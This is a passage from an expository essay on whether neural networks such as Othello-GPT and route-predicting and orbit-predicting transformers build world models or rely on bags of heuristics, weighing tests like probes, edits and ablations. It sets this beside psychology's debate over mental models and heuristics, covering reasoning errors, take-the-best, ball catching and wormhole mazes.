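Both networks have a usable representation of direction, but the researchers found no reliable record of individual intersections in either. The findings therefore don't overturn Vafa and colleagues' sceptical reading of these two networks.

The shortest-route network records more than the figure of 12.7 per cent suggests. That figure comes from averaged features, which identified the position 53.9 per cent of the time in a separate experiment, while a trained probe identified it 92.3 per cent of the time. The network therefore contains the information in some form, but there is little sign that it relies on the information the probe detects. Edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as predicted in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent for the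 averaged features.

Some of the behavioural tests are also harsh on these networks. Training only on shortest routes doesn't reward a network for giving much probability to a legal but roundabout move, yet the distinction test can count a low probability as an error. A detour puts the network on a kind of route that was not in its training data. The network still finds the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time, which is remarkable. It might do this by joining familiar stretches, since every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, but nobody has traced how it works.

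The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The network trained with simulated traffic has the same design as the random-route network and processed about 8.4 billion tokens in total, compared with 4.7 billion. Random rides cover situations that sensible rides leave out, as random games did in Othello.

A small independent experiment points to the same conclusion. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids whose squares had new names each time, so the models had to work out each grid from the route in their input. One model learned to continue random walks, and others learned to write shortest paths. The researchers then erased the activity at all earlier direction tokens from a given layer onwards. The random-walk model failed to close loops of 4 to 12 steps when the erasure began in an early layer,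 but made no errors when it began at layer 8 or later. By then the model had combined the directions into a stored position and no longer needed them. The shortest-path models depended on the directions through all 12 layers.

The random-walk model's last layers also grouped squares by the moves available from them, as the taxi network does. On very short walks, the model relied on a rule that favoured reversing the last move. Its accuracy dipped to 71 per cent at around 11 steps, before it came to rely mainly on its map. Further training with random walks as input improved one shortest-path model but did not change its basic method.

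### Can a map be coherent if the network can't rely on it?

The two sides apply different standards. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered the world if it accepts every valid sequence of moves and no others. The random-route network fails this test, and nothing found inside it could change that, because the test considers only output. The network does have a world model by the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A simple function of its activity matches the taxi's position, no simple function could get that position from the list of moves without the street plan, and changing that activity changes the output as predicted.

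The definition by output is a poor guide to what the network has learned, though it is the right one for a passenger, for whom an illegal turn is just as bad if the network has an accurate map. The rebuilt map mixed the network's knowledge of the streets with its errors about position, which made the network look ignorant of the streets. For the random-route network, "incoherent" describes the position tracking better than the map.

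Vafa and colleagues also cared because a network that learned a city from directions alone could give people a map without a survey of the streets, and scientists might learn about less familiar systems in the same way. Beckmann and colleagues' methods don't yet make this possible, because to find each intersection's feature they had to know where the taxi was on every training ride, which required the real map of Manhattan.

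## Which tests can tell the two accounts apart?

Correct answers can't show how a network works, because a large enough collection of rules can match a unified model on any finite set of inputs, if need be with one rule per input. A network could judge all 1,048,576 ten-move routes on the four-by-four grid correctly without tracking the walker's column and row. The evidence fits more than one explanation, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Wrong answers have the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues point out that the taxi network's illegal turns fitted both a bad map and a good map read from the wrong place.

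Testing more inputs helps only if the two accounts predict different behaviour on them. The route EENEE separated the two solutions on the grid, while a million ordinary routes might not. Chawla and colleagues similarly conclude from their networks trained on two versions of Othello that behaviour in positions where the games agree reveals little about the mechanism that handles the rare positions where they conflict. A network has to form its rules before it receives an input, so a bag of rules would need luck to succeed on many inputs unlike those in training, even though someone could in principle add rules afterwards to cover any of them.

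Researchers can also study a network's internal activity or how it learns, but several explanations may still fit even when they can see everything inside the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways, with different intermediate steps. For example, it can check for "at least one but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

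The researchers tested whether the network computed XOR using either of two candidate algorithms, and both passed. Whenever they swapped the activity matched to an intermediate step of an algorithm, the output changed as that algorithm predicted. Several parts of the network could also do the whole task alone, and each had more than one consistent interpretation. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A harder task provides more chances, but it also allows many more explanations.

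### Eight tests

Editing a stored fact mainly tests whether a network has a shared state. The other tests in this table mostly check whether it uses a compact procedure or many rules.

| Test | Prediction for a compact procedure or shared state | Prediction for separate local rules | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or rarer inputs | Accuracy holds up. | Accuracy falls where no rule fits. | A compact procedure can run out of layers. |
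| Pattern of errors | Errors drift in a systematic way. | Errors are scattered exceptions. | One crude rule can cause systematic errors. |
| Editing one fact | All its consequences change. | Only some consequences change. | The edit may come too late in the network. |
| Ablation | All kinds of case suffer. | One kind of case suffers. | A compact procedure can have separate parts. |
| Replacing neurons with written rules | A few related formulas are enough. | Many unrelated rules are necessary. | Parts of one procedure can look like separate rules. |
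| Reuse across tasks | Several tasks share a mechanism. | Each task has its own rules. | The shared mechanism may itself be a bag of rules. |
| Course of learning | Ability appears suddenly. | Ability builds up gradually. | Accuracy can jump long after the mechanism forms. |
| Description length | A short description is enough. | The description grows with the number of cases. | The length depends on the terms of the description. |

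The path-finding transformer that climbs a tree one edge per layer shows why failure on long inputs is ambiguous. Its backward search is compact, but the model has too few layers to complete a long path this way, so it then uses a heuristic.

Error patterns are also hard to interpret. Language models that add three numbers make very regular errors, but the cause is a shortcut that checks only the next column. The taxi network's invented streets looked scattered, but most came from the network losing track of its position on a good map. A more informative test is to specify a mechanism, work out which inputs it should get wrong, and then try them.

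An edit is a strong test if the researcher checks several consequences. If an edit moves the walker on the walled grid from column 2 to column 4, a step east should cause a bump, but a step west followed by a step east should not, and steps north should be unaffected. Changing one square inside Othello-GPT altered its legal moves in this way. But an edit may fail only because it was made in the wrong layer. Chawla and colleagues found that their networks represent both boards while both games remain plausible, and editing the middle layers can then switch between them. When one game is very unlikely, the network settles on the other early on, and only an edit to the early layers recovers the unlikely one.

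In arithmetic, switching off the neurons for one rule generally harmed the sums that rule covered more than other sums, but a procedure with separate parts could fail just as selectively. Failure on every sum wouldn't rule out a bag of heuristics either, because removing the attention heads that deliver the two numbers would ruin every sum even if many separate rules did the rest of the calculation.

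Replacing neurons with written descriptions worked for Othello-GPT, where Singh and colleagues used decision trees, and for the network that adds on a clock, where the replacements were trigonometric formulas. These networks are among the best examples of the two opposing accounts, so a successful replacement shows that the descriptions are accurate but doesn't show which account is right. The researcher then has to check whether the descriptions have anything in common, such as the five frequencies that the clock network's formulas share.

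Llama uses the same neurons to add months, hours and plain numbers, which is evidence against it having a separate list of rules for each. But Llama models also reuse many rule-like neurons for sums written in symbols, Python and words, so reuse doesn't guarantee a compact mechanism. Sudden learning doesn't guarantee one either. The clock network's accuracy on new pairs jumped thousands of training rounds after its clocks began to form.

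Description length comes closest to what people mean by "compact". The total is

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the description M, and L(D | M) is the length of the list of cases that it gets wrong. Storing "legal" or "illegal" for every ten-move route on the grid takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes, and four times as much for each extra move. A program that tracks column and row takes a few lines for routes of any length.

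But this compares descriptions of the task, and a network may use a long method even when a short one exists. Researchers therefore have to describe what the network does internally, and the terms they choose matter. For example, in the network that multiplies modulo 113, neurons that looked like noise became almost perfectly regular once Nguyen reordered the numbers. Some worlds, such as the streets of Manhattan, also have no short description.

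### Teaching a network something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network learns a small new task. A few examples never determine a whole function, so a learner has to fill the gaps, and its tendencies in doing so are its inductive bias. The researchers argue that a network with a world model should fill the gaps according to the state of the world.

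For example, a walker might start at position 1 in a corridor with five positions, numbered from left to right. The new task gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. The network receives some routes, each with the label of its final position. The routes RRL and RLR both end at position 2, so a network that learns in terms of positions should give them the same label, even if the examples included only one of them.

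Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 random datasets of 100 examples, each time fine-tuning a fresh copy of the network, which means training it further on the new examples. They then compared its predictions for pairs of inputs:

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here m is the fine-tuned network's prediction and φ is the true state. R is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D is high if inputs with different states tend to get different ones. A network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on R but fail on D. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

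The study tested five kinds of network. In the corridor, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D. An LSTM did much better, scoring 0.78 on R and 0.92 on D. For Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D.

Part of the explanation is that the networks group states by which moves are allowed next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 in the corridor all allow the same moves, and many pairs of different Othello boards have the same legal moves. The transformer's D score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five kinds of network showed this difference in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the Othello board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

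This grouping doesn't show that the finer detail is missing, since the taxi network groups intersections in the same way and still has a detailed map.

The Othello scores have another problem. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 on R and 0.84 on D, so learning the game appears to have weakened the bias towards the board. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it identified which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the untrained one.

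Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores learn such tasks better, but they give the correlations without their signs. In their published figures, higher combined scores go with larger errors on all three tasks they tried. An untrained recurrent network had the highest combined score and the worst results on two of the tasks. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that an Othello network ignores the board when it learns something new.

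### Orbits without gravity

The study's best-known experiment is about planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from their elliptical shape, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law that applies to much else:

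F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had made the same step from Kepler to Newton.

They first fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. One result was

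F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

This formula makes no physical sense because it doesn't include distance. Moving a planet twice as far away would leave the force unchanged, when it should fall to a quarter. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's.

As a control, the researchers used a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar training examples. The formula search recovered Newton's law from the program's predictions every time, so the training examples were sufficient for a learner given these values.

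Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The second claim goes too far. All five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, a formula search can easily return a different formula for each sample. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but not that it contained five other laws.

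### Two replies from 2026

Fine-tuning may destroy the representations it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but also tested the network without changing it, by training a linear probe on one of its layers. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation for the network's own predictions was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy depended on what the network had computed from those positions.

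Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow range of the new examples, in which the star always had the same mass. That could explain the failure on our own solar system, but it doesn't explain the larger experiment, where the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass and the formulas were still nonsense.

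Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained several networks on a simulated supernova, and none predicted it well. A linear probe's estimates of the supernova's energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned the answer from the new examples.

The probe shows that information about the force is available in the network, but does not show that the network uses it. Both studies can therefore be right, because the network may contain most of the information it needs to calculate the force and still not use it when learning from a few examples.

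*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to Vafa and colleagues' decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and make each bin a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two tokens, and the network never fully learned how they fit together. A linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on their square. In a simpler one-dimensional test, doubling the number of bins made the gap between R² and 1 about 2.5 times as large.

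Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain coordinates, and added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions the networks could see. Under Newton's laws, two are nearly enough:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is a short time step, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out something like a. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The researchers used linear probes to look for both methods:

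| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with the longer view also made better predictions, so choosing networks by accuracy would have favoured Kepler's model. This result shows a gap in the fine-tuning test, because a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may have either a bag of heuristics or a different compact model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to choose a world model before they can test for it. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would learn forces from a few examples.

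### Two ways to follow a shuffle

The most successful attempt to distinguish mechanisms compares several signs in the same networks. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. Many other state-tracking tasks can be converted into the five-object version.

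Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two and then the last two again. The order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

One method, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring moves before applying them to the cups. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two moves the first cup to the end. The four swaps do this twice, which turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. Each layer can double the number of moves combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves, since 2⁷ is 128.

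The other method starts with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Four is even, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The other three orders need an odd number of swaps. A network can find the parity in a few layers by counting the odd moves, regardless of their order. It then uses something like the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining possibilities. Like the arithmetic neuron that promotes multiples of 13, parity correctly narrows the options but can't determine the answer alone.

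Both methods give the right order on sequences of the length used in training. The following signs distinguish them:

| Test | Associative algorithm | Parity shortcut first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Parity is readable only in the last layer, or not at all. | Parity is readable in early layers, before the full order. |
| Activation patching | Parity and the rest of the answer change together. | The patch can restore the rest of the answer but leave the parity wrong. |
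| Attention | No head concentrates on odd moves. | Some early heads concentrate on odd moves. |
| Longer sequences | Parity and order start to fail at the same length. | Order fails first. |
| Course of learning | Parity and order improve together. | Parity comes first, then order. |

For the patching test, the researchers changed the first move in a sequence, then copied back activity from the original sequence, one layer at a time and up to a chosen position. In the attention test, one head in a three-object network that used the shortcut paid significantly more attention to odd moves at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested. In a three-object network without the shortcut, the highest figure for any head was 3 per cent. The probe and patching tests always indicated the same method for a given network.

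Chance plays a large part in which method a network learns. Changing only the order of the training examples could switch the method. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the shortcut if they had not. Size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome. Models first trained to predict parity learned the shortcut, even Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. Untrained models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain rearrangements tended to occur together.

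The method a network learns affects how well it handles longer sequences. In another experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, and all five were perfect at 25 moves. The two that learned the associative algorithm could then handle 50 moves without training on sequences that long, while the three that learned the shortcut could not.

Li and colleagues warn that the signs are "necessary, but not sufficient" for either method, and that the real mechanisms are probably messier. The signs do count against some alternatives, such as updating the order one move per layer. Both kinds of network work out the full order, so both have the state, though they compute it differently. A researcher who found only the parity heads might have concluded that the network used a heuristic, and missed the more general procedure that does the rest of the computation.

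### Combining the tests

The strongest evidence that a network uses a shared state combines a probe that finds the state, edits with several effects that the researcher predicted in advance, and an ablation that removes the state and worsens performance on the task. A probe alone may pick up information that the network ignores. A single successful edit may have worked by accident, and an ablation may have removed something else along with the state.

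*Case Study*, an online assessment of the original Othello study, credits it with a claim that experiments could have refuted and with edits that changed the predicted moves. But the study did not remove the board representation to see whether the network needed it, or vary the strength of the edits to see whether the effect grew with them. The assessment also rates the study as weak on ruling out heuristics that merely correlate with the board. Later work on Othello-GPT's neurons fills part of this gap, though it found local rules that build and read the board representation, not rules that replace it.

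To establish how a network computes its answers, a researcher needs different evidence: a written description that can replace the neurons it describes, ablations that harm performance on the cases the description picks out, and a correct prediction of which unusual inputs the network will get wrong. The prediction matters most because a bag of rules and a compact procedure should differ in which unusual inputs they get wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might give up on finding a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network. An explanation that holds only on familiar inputs would not meet even that standard.

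No single test can tell the two accounts apart, because each relies on an assumption that only another test can check. Fine-tuning tests rely on further training leaving the network's knowledge intact, and a probe on the unchanged network showed that it may not. Probing relies on the network using the information that the probe reads, which researchers can confirm only by editing the network's internal state. Even a successful edit doesn't show whether one procedure or many rules produced that state. For Othello-GPT, researchers have replaced neurons with written rules and used ablation to impair selected moves, but they have not yet used the rules to predict which rare positions will lead it to make an illegal move.

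## Do people rely on mental models or on a toolbox of heuristics?

Psychologists argued over a similar question about people long before transformers existed. One tradition holds that people think by building an internal model of a situation and working out what would happen in it. Another holds that people have a collection of simple rules, each suited to one kind of problem, and that these rules often work as well as a more thorough method.

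### Models in the head

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik set out the view that people rely on mental models in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out different actions in the model before taking any of them. In 1948 the American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats in a maze learn a "cognitive map" of its layout as well as a series of turns, and that people do much the same. *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, from Mapping as Process, argues that an idealised notion of maps shaped how Tolman interpreted the maze experiments.

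Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to reasoning. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he proposes that people build a model of each possibility the premises allow and look for conclusions that hold in all the models. Suppose the premises are that A, B and C are in a row from left to right, D is in front of A, and E is in front of C. Anyone who pictures this layout can see that D is to the left of E, although that isn't one of the premises.

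One experiment told participants that all of the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most participants concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers. This doesn't follow, because the gourmets who drink wine might all be from elsewhere. When "Italians" replaced "wine-drinkers", very few people made the same mistake.

On Johnson-Laird's account, people start with the same kind of model in both versions of the problem, such as three French gourmets, two of whom are also wine-drinkers or Italians. They stop there when the model leads to a believable conclusion, that some of the French are wine-drinkers. When it leads to the conclusion that some of the French are Italians, they keep looking and find a second model, in which the Italians are two other gourmets. The result counts against the idea that people just answer "some" when a premise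 contains "some", since both versions have such a premise, but stopping at the first believable answer is also a rule of thumb.

The theory also predicts particular errors. To save memory, people's models usually represent what is true and leave out what is false. Johnson-Laird's example is a hand of cards about which only one of these statements is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
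- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

In one experiment, people were told that only one of three statements about playing cards was true. When asked whether an ace was possible, 95 per cent said yes. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make the first two statements true. People think of the ways each statement could be true and forget that the other two must then be false. They got 15 per cent of such problems right, compared with 91 per cent of control problems where forgetting this doesn't lead to a wrong answer. A computer program based on the theory of mental models had predicted the errors.

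### One good reason

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues call their alternative the adaptive toolbox. Each heuristic in it has a search rule (where to look for information), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (how to choose). Goldstein and Gigerenzer require such heuristics to be precise enough to model on a computer and to exploit how information is structured in the environment.

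This differs from the better-known work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who accepted that heuristics are often useful but studied them mainly as a source of bias. In their most famous problem, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) object that this research still treats the laws of probability as the standard for good reasoning. They prefer to ask how well a rule works in the world, given limited time and knowledge.

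Their main example is a heuristic called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. If they recognise only one of the cities, they choose it. If they recognise both, they go through a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, stop at the first cue that only one city has, and choose that city. A cue's reliability, called its validity, is how often the city that has it is the larger one when the other city lacks it.

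| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Major-league football team | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate code | 75% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | Yes | Yes |

The search stops at "state capital" and gives the correct answer, Hamburg. The licence plate favours Cologne but is not considered. Neither city has either of the two remaining cues, so counting every cue would give a tie at five each.

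In a trained network, a bag of heuristics is a set of many rules whose outputs are added together, so take-the-best is not one. Counting the cues that favor each option would be closer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein class neural networks with the methods they argue against, because several weak cues in a network can together outweigh a strong one.

They tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of Germany's 83 largest cities, using simulated people who knew different amounts about them. It chose the larger city 65.8 per cent of the time. Multiple regression, a statistical method that gives every cue a weight, scored 65.7 per cent, even though it used the cities' actual populations to set the weights. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, while regression used all 20.

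Knowing less sometimes helped. A simulated person who recognised half the cities and knew nothing else could use recognition on about half the pairs. Recognition was right 80 per cent of the time, a figure taken from a survey of 26 students in Chicago, and guesses on the other pairs were right half the time:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Someone who recognised every city but knew nothing about them would have had to guess every time and would have scored only 0.5.

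The contest shows that take-the-best works, but it doesn't test whether people use it. Studies of real choices provide some evidence about how people decide. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report an experiment in which the recognition rule predicted about 90 to 100 per cent of each person's choices. Todd (2005) cites a study in which people looking for an apartment checked only 6 of 25 cues, which fits a limited search but doesn't single out take-the-best.

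### When ignoring information helps

Regression set its weights on the same cities it was tested on, so the contest can't show whether ignoring information improves predictions about new cases. Statistics gives a reason why it might:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, over many possible samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the error that no method can remove.

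Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, so its mean squared error, apart from noise, is 3² + 1 = 10. A flexible method has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of examples, so its error is 20 with 5 examples and 2 with 50. The simple rule has a lower error whenever there are fewer than 10 examples, despite its bias.

Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, which a small sample is less likely to distort than a full set of weights. It also loses little accuracy when the cues overlap, because the later ones add little information. If the ideal weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, it loses none, because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones. It does badly when many independent cues matter about equally and there are enough examples to learn their weights.

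*Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), a book by Gigerenzer, Todd and their research group, reports a comparison of regression and the take-the-best heuristic on 20 data sets. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit the methods (77 per cent against 75), but take-the-best was more accurate on new data (71 per cent against 68).

### Running to catch a ball

A baseball fielder running to catch a high ball could use either a mental model or a heuristic. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes one account, in which the fielder takes in the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, simulates the rest of its flight, and runs to the predicted landing point. In the other account, the fielder follows a rule known as the gaze heuristic and predicts nothing.

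In the version of the heuristic that researchers usually test, the fielder runs so that the tangent of the angle of gaze rises at a constant rate. This tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. In popular descriptions, the fielder keeps the angle itself constant.

Take a ball that lands 40 metres from the batter after 4 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, and taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, it is 15, 20 and 15 metres up after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. This is what fielders would see if they stood still:

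| Distance from batter | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 0.60 | 1.33 | 3.00 | The rise is speeding up, so run back. |
| 40 m | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | The rise is steady, so stay. |
| 50 m | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 | The rise is slowing down, so run in. |

The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its landing point or the strength of gravity.

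Both accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths, so ordinary catches can't show which is right. Fink, Foo and Warren therefore used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Twelve university baseball and softball players wore headsets and ran freely in a space 40 feet square (Brown Alumni Magazine, *How to Catch a Fly Ball*, 2010). Their movements fitted the gaze rule and not a predicted trajectory. According to Brown University (2010), Warren saw this as evidence against the popular idea that people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

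Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, reached the opposite conclusion by changing gravity. They analysed 11 people, each of whom ran to intercept about 900 virtual footballs under normal gravity or gravity 10 per cent weaker or stronger. The gaze rule contains no value for gravity, but their predictive model does. At the start of the flight, it estimates the remaining time as

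T = 2sγ̇ / (gθ)

where s is the ball's real diameter, θ is its apparent size, γ̇ is how fast the angle of gaze is rising, and g is gravity. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger than a person assumes, a flight with 3 seconds left will seem to have 3.3.

In stronger gravity, people's paths curved more when they ran forwards and less when they ran backwards, as the model predicted. The gaze rule predicted a symmetrical pattern, even with extra adjustable settings. The best fit came from a mixture of 19 per cent Earth's gravity and 81 per cent the simulated value. Using this mixture would reduce the error in the example from 0.3 seconds to about 0.05. People seem to have expected normal gravity but adjusted quickly to what they saw.

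Aguado and López-Moliner say the earlier study could not have detected this, because their model and the gaze rule make almost the same predictions when gravity is normal. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. Fink's ball left its natural path in mid-flight, while theirs always followed a parabola. Their ball also disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to judge when it would come down, which may have encouraged them to predict.

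Other evidence suggests that people know more about a ball's flight than the gaze rule requires. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, hid part of the flight and found that people's errors were consistent with prior knowledge of gravity. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that people don't use the gaze rule to judge whether they can reach a ball.

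The 2025 model keeps updating its estimate from what the fielder sees, much as the gaze rule does. It adds only two facts about the world, gravity and the size of the ball, so it is also far from a full simulation of the flight.

### Mazes with impossible shortcuts

If people have cognitive maps, the maps should be consistent, with each place in one position. Warren, Rothman and colleagues, in *Wormholes in virtual space*, tested this with a maze that no consistent map could fit. People in headsets walked through a virtual hedge maze with a home position and eight objects. Two of its corridors contained "wormholes", which moved the walker 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the surroundings by 90 degrees, without any visible jump.

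Of the 39 people in the main experiment, 20 learned this maze and 19 learned the same maze without wormholes. All of them practised walking from home to each object along direct paths that avoided the wormholes, which gave them enough information for a consistent map. Some then found routes through the corridors. For the others the maze disappeared when they reached one object, and they had to walk straight to where they thought another one was. Warren and colleagues compared three accounts of what people had learned:

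| What people learn | Do they prefer shorter routes? | Where do their shortcuts point? |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent map | Yes | At the object's position as learned from home |
| A network of connections without distances | No | In no particular direction |
| A labelled graph, with rough distances and angles for each connection | Yes | Towards where the wormhole route would lead, 45° away |

The results fitted the labelled graph. People took the shorter wormhole routes in 84 per cent of trials, and their shortcuts near the wormholes were off by an average of 37 degrees, compared with 4 degrees in the ordinary maze. Someone with a labelled graph can take such shortcuts by adding up the remembered distances and turns along a route, without placing everything on one map.

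A distorted map can't easily explain this. On any flat map, the direction from the cactus to the bookcase is exactly opposite to the direction back, but people's shortcuts between such pairs differed from exact opposites by an average of 75 degrees. In a second experiment, with 11 people, the shortcut to an object near a wormhole crossed the shortcut to its neighbour in 66 per cent of cases, so that the two objects swapped order. Nobody in the first experiment noticed anything strange about the maze, and only one person in the second did.

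The argument is weakest where it generalizes from an impossible maze to ordinary places. Both accounts predict accurate shortcuts in the ordinary maze, so the results there can't show which kind of knowledge people used. Warren and colleagues argue that a single mechanism for both mazes is the simpler explanation, since the two groups learned equally fast and individuals' shortcuts varied by similar amounts. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, think the same person may have both kinds of knowledge and use whichever suits the surroundings. In *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*, Glennerster (2020) describes a separate pointing experiment with wormholes. An inconsistent layout, with regions that could rotate independently, also fitted those results best.

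This evidence counts against a consistent map, but it doesn't show that people rely only on a collection of habits. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) found that the routes and detours people took most often were ones they had not travelled while learning. A labelled graph is still a stored model of the surroundings, although its distances and angles don't have to be consistent with each other.

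### Which tool, and which model?

A toolbox theory needs a rule for which heuristic people use in each situation. If researchers can pick the heuristic after they have seen the behaviour, the theory can explain almost anything. *Computational elements of natural vision* raises this problem for catching, where researchers have proposed several rules but it is unclear how people would switch between them. It discusses an alternative that treats catching as one problem of optimal control under uncertainty. In 2006, Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed instead that people learn from feedback which strategies work well and use those more often.

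Another objection is that descriptions of take-the-best leave out the hardest step, which is putting the cues in order. Checking nine cues on 3,403 pairs of cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's own results offer a partial reply. A version that tried the cues in random order averaged 64.7 per cent correct, only 1.1 points below take-the-best. The order mattered most for simulated people who knew everything about the cities, where the gap widened to about 4 points.

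The opposite complaint is made about the theory of mental models, that it is too flexible to test. People may build one model or several, and may stop early or keep searching, so the theory can fit many results. Johnson-Laird's best reply is that it also makes risky predictions, such as the error about the ace. It also predicts that problems get harder as the number of possibilities grows. About 75 per cent of Princeton students' conclusions were right when two "or" statements left two possibilities, but fewer than 30 per cent were right when the statements left five.

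However, Johnson-Laird describes people who solved the same problem in different ways. Some drew a diagram of the possibilities, some turned the premises into a chain of "if" statements, and some assumed part of the conclusion and followed it through. Johnson-Laird (2015) also discusses a rival to the theory's core assumptions, a "new paradigm" that bases human reasoning on probability. The errors with cards are good evidence about how people handle "or" in a puzzle, but weaker evidence that everyday thinking depends on models.

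### People who do both

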